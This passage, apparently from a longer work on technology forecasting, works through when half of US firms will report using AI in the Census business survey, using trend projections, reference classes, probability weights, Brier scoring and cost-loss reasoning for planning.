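A version of the question precise enough to bet on is when the Census survey will first show, twice in a row, that at least 50% of businesses with employees used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. This counts a florist who asked a chatbot to write one advertisement, so it measures how widely AI has spread, not how much firms rely on it. Requiring two surveys in a row guards against an unrepresentative sample. The published share fell from 18.9% to 17.5% in two weeks early in 2026, and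 it is unlikely that one in seventy American firms stopped using AI in that time.

Other measures would change the answer by years. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69% of executives said their firms already used AI. Willison's chart of Census data shows AI use among firms with at least 250 employees rising from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, a pace that would take it past half in 2027.

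The wording of the survey matters just as much. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) explains that the main European survey covers eight named technologies, used for any purpose. If narrow and broad use were related in the United States as they are in Europe, about 45% of American firms would have been using AI in October 2025. The Census Bureau broadened its own question a month later and found 17%. The gap may exist because the European relationship doesn't hold in America, or because a list of technologies reminds respondents of uses they had forgotten. Either way, a forecaster who doesn't name the survey could start from the wrong adoption rate.

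The survey's wording can also change before the forecast's date arrives. Since October 19, 2026, it has asked firms about "Super Intelligence or SI" because of an executive order, with a note that this used to be called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share answering "do not know" then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while "yes" fell slightly, from 24.6% to 24.2%. Nobody has established that the new name caused this. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share saying yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%.

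The bureau's headline figure includes "do not know" answers in the total, so the forecast should too. If those answers stay at 13.9%, 58% of the firms that answer yes or no will have to say yes for AI to reach the threshold. The forecast also needs a rule for further changes to the survey. A simple one is to accept any new wording that covers the same technology and all business functions, and to cancel the bet if the survey ends.

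### Computers, electricity and social media

Goldschlag collects several earlier technologies as a reference class. In 1984, 24.6% of employed American adults used a computer at work, and the same share of firms reported using AI in the survey period ending October 4, 2026. Computers took another thirteen years to reach half of workers. The table shows when AI would reach half of firms if it took as long as each earlier technology did. For electricity and social media, the time comes from a logistic curve through the two known shares.

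| Reference class | Known shares | Time from 24.6% to 50% | Date for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, among adults | 5% in 2005, over 40% in 2010 | 2 years | End of 2028 |
| Electricity, as a share of factory horsepower | 9% in 1909, 53% in 1929 | 9 years | End of 2035 |
| Computers, among employed adults | 24.6% in 1984, 49.8% in 1997 | 13 years | Autumn 2039 |
| Industrial robots, among factories | 12% in 2021, sixty years after the first | Not yet reached | None |

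The choice of reference class therefore moves the date by more than a decade, and none of the four is a close match. Electric motors, office computers and robots all cost a lot, and factories had to rearrange their work to benefit from the motors. A firm can start using AI on the computers it already has, for the price of a subscription or less. A firm also counts as a user as soon as one employee uses AI for one task, so half of firms should be using AI before half of workers are. Both differences suggest that thirteen years is too long. Social media probably spread too easily to be a good guide, since people joined for free, in their own time, without asking a manager or a lawyer.

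AI has spread much faster through firms than computers did through the workforce. The share of firms using AI in the Census data rose by more than seven percentage points in under a year, while the share of workers using computers rose by about two points a year. Computers are therefore a poor guide to AI's present speed, but they may still be useful evidence of how growth slows later.

### Three projections

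About 18% of firms used AI in December 2025 and about 22% in August 2026, a rise of four percentage points in eight months, or half a point a month. Reaching half of all firms requires another 28 points, which a simple straight-line projection puts 56 months later, in April 2031.

A logistic curve needs one more step. If K is the ceiling, the highest share that AI will ever reach, then

g(F) = ln(F/(K − F))

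rises by the same amount every month. With a ceiling of 100%, g goes from −1.52 at 18% to −1.27 at 22%, a rise of 0.25 in eight months. At 50% it is zero, so it has to rise by another 1.27. That takes about 40 months, until December 2029. With a ceiling of 60%, g rises by 0.30 over the same eight months but has another 2.16 to go, because half of all firms is then five-sixths of everyone who will ever adopt. That takes 57 months, until May 2031.

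Newer figures are in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, where the consultancy Kent Applied lists every Census result under the "any business function" question. They run from 17.3% in the period ending November 16, 2025 to 24.6% in the last period before the name change, 46 weeks later.

| Method | From 18% and 22% | From 17.3% and 24.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | April 2031 | October 2029 |
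| Logistic curve, ceiling of 100% | December 2029 | December 2028 |
| Logistic curve, ceiling of 60% | May 2031 | December 2029 |

Two extra months of data have brought the dates forward by 12 to 18 months, which is a good reason to distrust any line through two points. A straight line from January 25 to July 12 reaches half in July 2031, while one that starts two weeks later, when the share happened to dip, and ends on October 4 reaches half in February 2029. Using all 24 surveys is better because one strange result then has little influence. The best-fitting straight line rises by 8.1 points a year and reaches half at the start of 2030.

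That line doesn't show that the share's growth sped up, though, from about 6 percentage points a year over the first twelve surveys to about 11 over the last twelve. The share would reach half in January 2031 if the slower rate returned, and two years sooner if the faster rate continued.

There is also a reason to be careful about the faster rate. *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* explains that the Census Bureau draws a new sample of businesses every year, and it finished collecting answers from the previous one on July 26, 2026. In the new sample, the share using AI rose by 2.8 points in ten weeks, compared with 4.2 points in the previous 34. The bureau divides each sample into six groups that answer in turn, so the six surveys from those ten weeks each went to different businesses. The acceleration may well be real, since growth had already picked up in May and June, but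 confirming it will take another few months of data.

A trend line that fits past data well can still forecast poorly. Malik (2025), in *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America*, found that a straight line explained 86% of the variation in answers to the older, narrower question, about using AI to produce goods or services. The share of firms doing so rose from about 4% in September 2023 to just over 7% in April 2025. Extending that rise by five months gives about 8%, but the actual share in September 2025 was 10%. The same line wouldn't reach 50% until about 2048.

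Logistic curves have misled forecasters in the opposite direction. According to *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), the best-fitting logistic curve explains only 70% of the variation in McKinsey's nine yearly figures for AI adoption, because adoption didn't closely follow an S-shaped path. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that each new wave of capabilities raises the ceiling, as happened with electricity and computing, so a curve with a fixed ceiling will underestimate the final level. The paper replaces the single curve with three overlapping ones. This is plausible, but forecasters then have to estimate a ceiling, a speed and a midpoint for a wave that has barely begun.

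Another year of data won't show where the ceiling is. The straight line from the newest figures reaches 33% by October 2027, the curve with a ceiling of 60% reaches 34%, and the curve with a ceiling of 100% reaches 35%. The survey can move by more than a point for no obvious reason, so we could hardly use it to distinguish the three forecasts.

More than half of American workers already use a computer at work, so we can test the three methods against the date when use reached half. Tech Monitor reports that 25% of American workers used a computer at work in 1984 and 37% in 1989. From those two figures, the straight line reaches 50% in early 1995, the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% in mid-1994, and the one with a ceiling of 60% in late 1996. The actual date was about October 1997, so all three were one to three years too early. This is only one technology, but it suggests that growth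 can slow down well before a technology reaches half of its possible users.

Figures from other rich countries give a similar date for AI. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy economies, reports that 8.7% of firms used AI in 2023, 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025 (OECD, 2026). If the share keeps rising by six points a year, it will reach 50% in 2030. The OECD itself expects a slightly lower share of about 45% by the end of the decade, and more than 80% among large firms, according to *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. These figures cover only firms with at least ten employees, as WAM's *AI adoption accelerates across OECD; major gaps persist among businesses and generations* (2026) notes, so they are only a rough check on the American projection.

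### Whether to double the time

A popular rule of thumb for technology forecasts is to double the expert's estimate of how long something will take. Doubling brings the forecast closer to the truth whenever the technology takes more than 1.5 times as long as predicted. The honors students in Waterloo took about 1.6 times as long as they predicted, so doubling would have helped them slightly, making their average prediction 12 days too late instead of 22 days too early.

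The table tries the rule on five forecasts from earlier sections.

| Forecast | Years forecast | Years taken | Original error | Error after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, driverless rides for the public | 5 | 8 | 3 years too early | 2 years too late |
| Just, cultured meat on sale | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2 years too early | 1.2 years too early |
| Memphis Meats, cultured meat in restaurants | 1.8 | 5.3 | 3.5 years too early | 1.7 years too early |
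| Kurzweil, computer beats the best chess players | 10 | 7 | 3 years too late | 13 years too late |
| Farmer and Lafond, solar modules at 15 cents a watt | 17 | At most 11 | At least 6 years too late | At least 23 years too late |

Doubling improves all three dates that companies gave for their own products. It makes the other two dates, from Kurzweil and from Farmer and Lafond, much worse, because those forecasters were extending steady trends and had no product to promote. The cases are hand-picked, and the company promises are well known partly because they failed, so any rule that delays them will seem to work. Doubling also can't help when a product never arrives. Doubling Ford's five years for driverless taxis gives roughly 2026, but the business closed in 2022.

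Firms' forecasts of their own AI use provide a fairer test, since nobody chose them for being wrong. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, two economists at the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares the AI use that firms predicted six months ahead in a Census survey with the use they reported six months later. The bureau's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* puts the average gap at less than two percentage points. Adoption was slower than firms expected at first, then briefly faster, and has recently been close to expectations.

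According to TechInformed, firms in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. At that pace, growth of a quarter takes about ten months, so doubling the forecast from six months to twelve would have been more accurate. In late 2025, over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. Doubling that forecast would have put the date half a year too late. The doubling rule therefore stopped working on the same survey within about two years, and a forecaster could not have known from the 2023 answers when to drop it.

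So there is no good case for doubling the three years that the straight line gives for half of all firms, which would move the date to late 2032. Nobody is using the straight-line date to raise money. The computer example does justify allowing for a slowdown, but assigning it a probability is better than applying a multiplier.

### From dates to probabilities

A single date leaves out the chance that something unusual happens. A forecaster can instead list a few possible futures, estimate how likely each one is, and spread that probability over the years. The weights below are judgments, and another careful forecaster could easily differ by ten percentage points on any of them.

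Suppose there is a 55% chance that present growth roughly continues. Most projections from the newest data fall between late 2028 and early 2031, so a bell curve centered on the end of 2029, with a standard deviation of one year, covers them fairly well.

The estimated chance of a sudden rise in AI use is 10%, split evenly between half of firms using AI by the end of 2027 and reaching that level in 2028. Reaching it by the end of 2027 would take a rise of about 20 percentage points a year, nearly twice the fastest recent rate. That could happen if the makers of accounting and office software switched AI on for all their customers, or if the Census Bureau broadened its survey question again.

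A slowdown like the one for computers gets 20%, spread evenly from 2031 to 2040. The remaining 15% is for a date after 2040 or never. A quarter of firms already use AI, but recent figures from the sectors that use it most are some reason to keep that last probability as high as 15%. The U.S. Census Bureau put the share of firms using AI at 39.7% in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance in spring 2026, and neither had changed significantly since December. Only about 14% of retailers used AI, and 17% expected to within six months. If software companies and banks level off below half, shops and building firms are unlikely to bring the national figure above half.

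| Half of firms by the end of | Sudden rise | Present growth | Slowdown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| 2028 | 10% | 9% | 0% | 19% |
| 2029 | 10% | 28% | 0% | 38% |
| 2030 | 10% | 46% | 0% | 56% |
| 2032 | 10% | 55% | 4% | 69% |
| 2035 | 10% | 55% | 10% | 75% |
| 2040 | 10% | 55% | 20% | 85% |

The most likely deployment date is around the end of 2029, but the chance that deployment has happened doesn't reach 50% until August 2030. The two dates differ because a technology can arrive much later than expected, or never, but it can't arrive more than about three years early if it was forecast to be three years away. A forecaster who reports only the most likely date will therefore tend to be too early, even if they understand the trend perfectly.

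### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score of a forecast is (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The outcome for hoverboards by 2015 was 0, so a forecaster who gave them a 90% chance in 1989 scores 0.81, and one who gave them a 10% chance scores 0.01.

The score rewards honesty in the long run. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who states p can expect to score

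q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

on average. The second term is the same for everybody, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so nobody can expect to gain by exaggerating.

On a single event, however, the worse forecaster often gets the better score. Suppose the true chance of a hoverboard by 2015 were 30%. Someone who said 30% would have an expected Brier score of 0.21, and someone who said 10% would have an expected score of 0.25, where lower is better. But there would be a 70% chance that no hoverboard arrived, and then the person who said 10% would score 0.01 and the person who said 30% would score 0.09. A single event therefore can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose one forecaster's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time and another's come true 60% of the time. Telling them apart takes about 84 separate forecasts if the gap is to be twice the standard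 error.

The seven rows of the table count as one forecast because one date will settle all of them, but they do give partial credit for being close. If AI use reaches half of firms in June 2029, the table's average score over the seven rows is 0.11, while someone who was certain of 2029 scores a perfect zero. If it reaches half in January 2030 instead, the table scores 0.08 and the person who was certain scores 0.14. To find out which forecaster is better, we would need to compare their forecasts for many unrelated technologies.

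### The date to prepare for

The most likely date is often the wrong one to plan around. Suppose an insurer needs to write a new policy for small businesses, covering mistakes made by AI, by the time half of its customers use AI. Writing the policy costs $1 million, but not having it in time would cost $20 million in claims that the old policy failed to exclude.

If preparation prevents the whole loss, it is worth paying for once the chance of needing it is greater than the cost divided by the loss, here 1/20, or 5%. If the insurer's customers are typical of American firms, there is a 6% chance that half of them will be using AI by the end of 2027. The insurer should therefore be ready by then, even though there is a 94% chance that it will be early. If the policy takes a year to write, work has to begin by the end of 2026. Preparing by that date doesn't mean that the insurer expects half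 of firms to use AI in 2027, and its managers shouldn't tell investors that it does.

If the policy cost $5 million, the threshold would be 25%. The total in the table passes that level during 2029, so the insurer could wait. Waiting would also let it see more survey results, which come out every two weeks, before deciding. The insurer might write a draft now and hire staff only if the share is well above 35% by October 2027, which would mean AI was spreading faster than in any of the three projections.

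The same reasoning would have helped in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. A hospital that gave his five-year forecast a 20% chance had good reason to test the software and teach its trainees to use it. Stopping the training would have made sense only if the hospital was nearly certain he was right, because a shortage would take years to repair.
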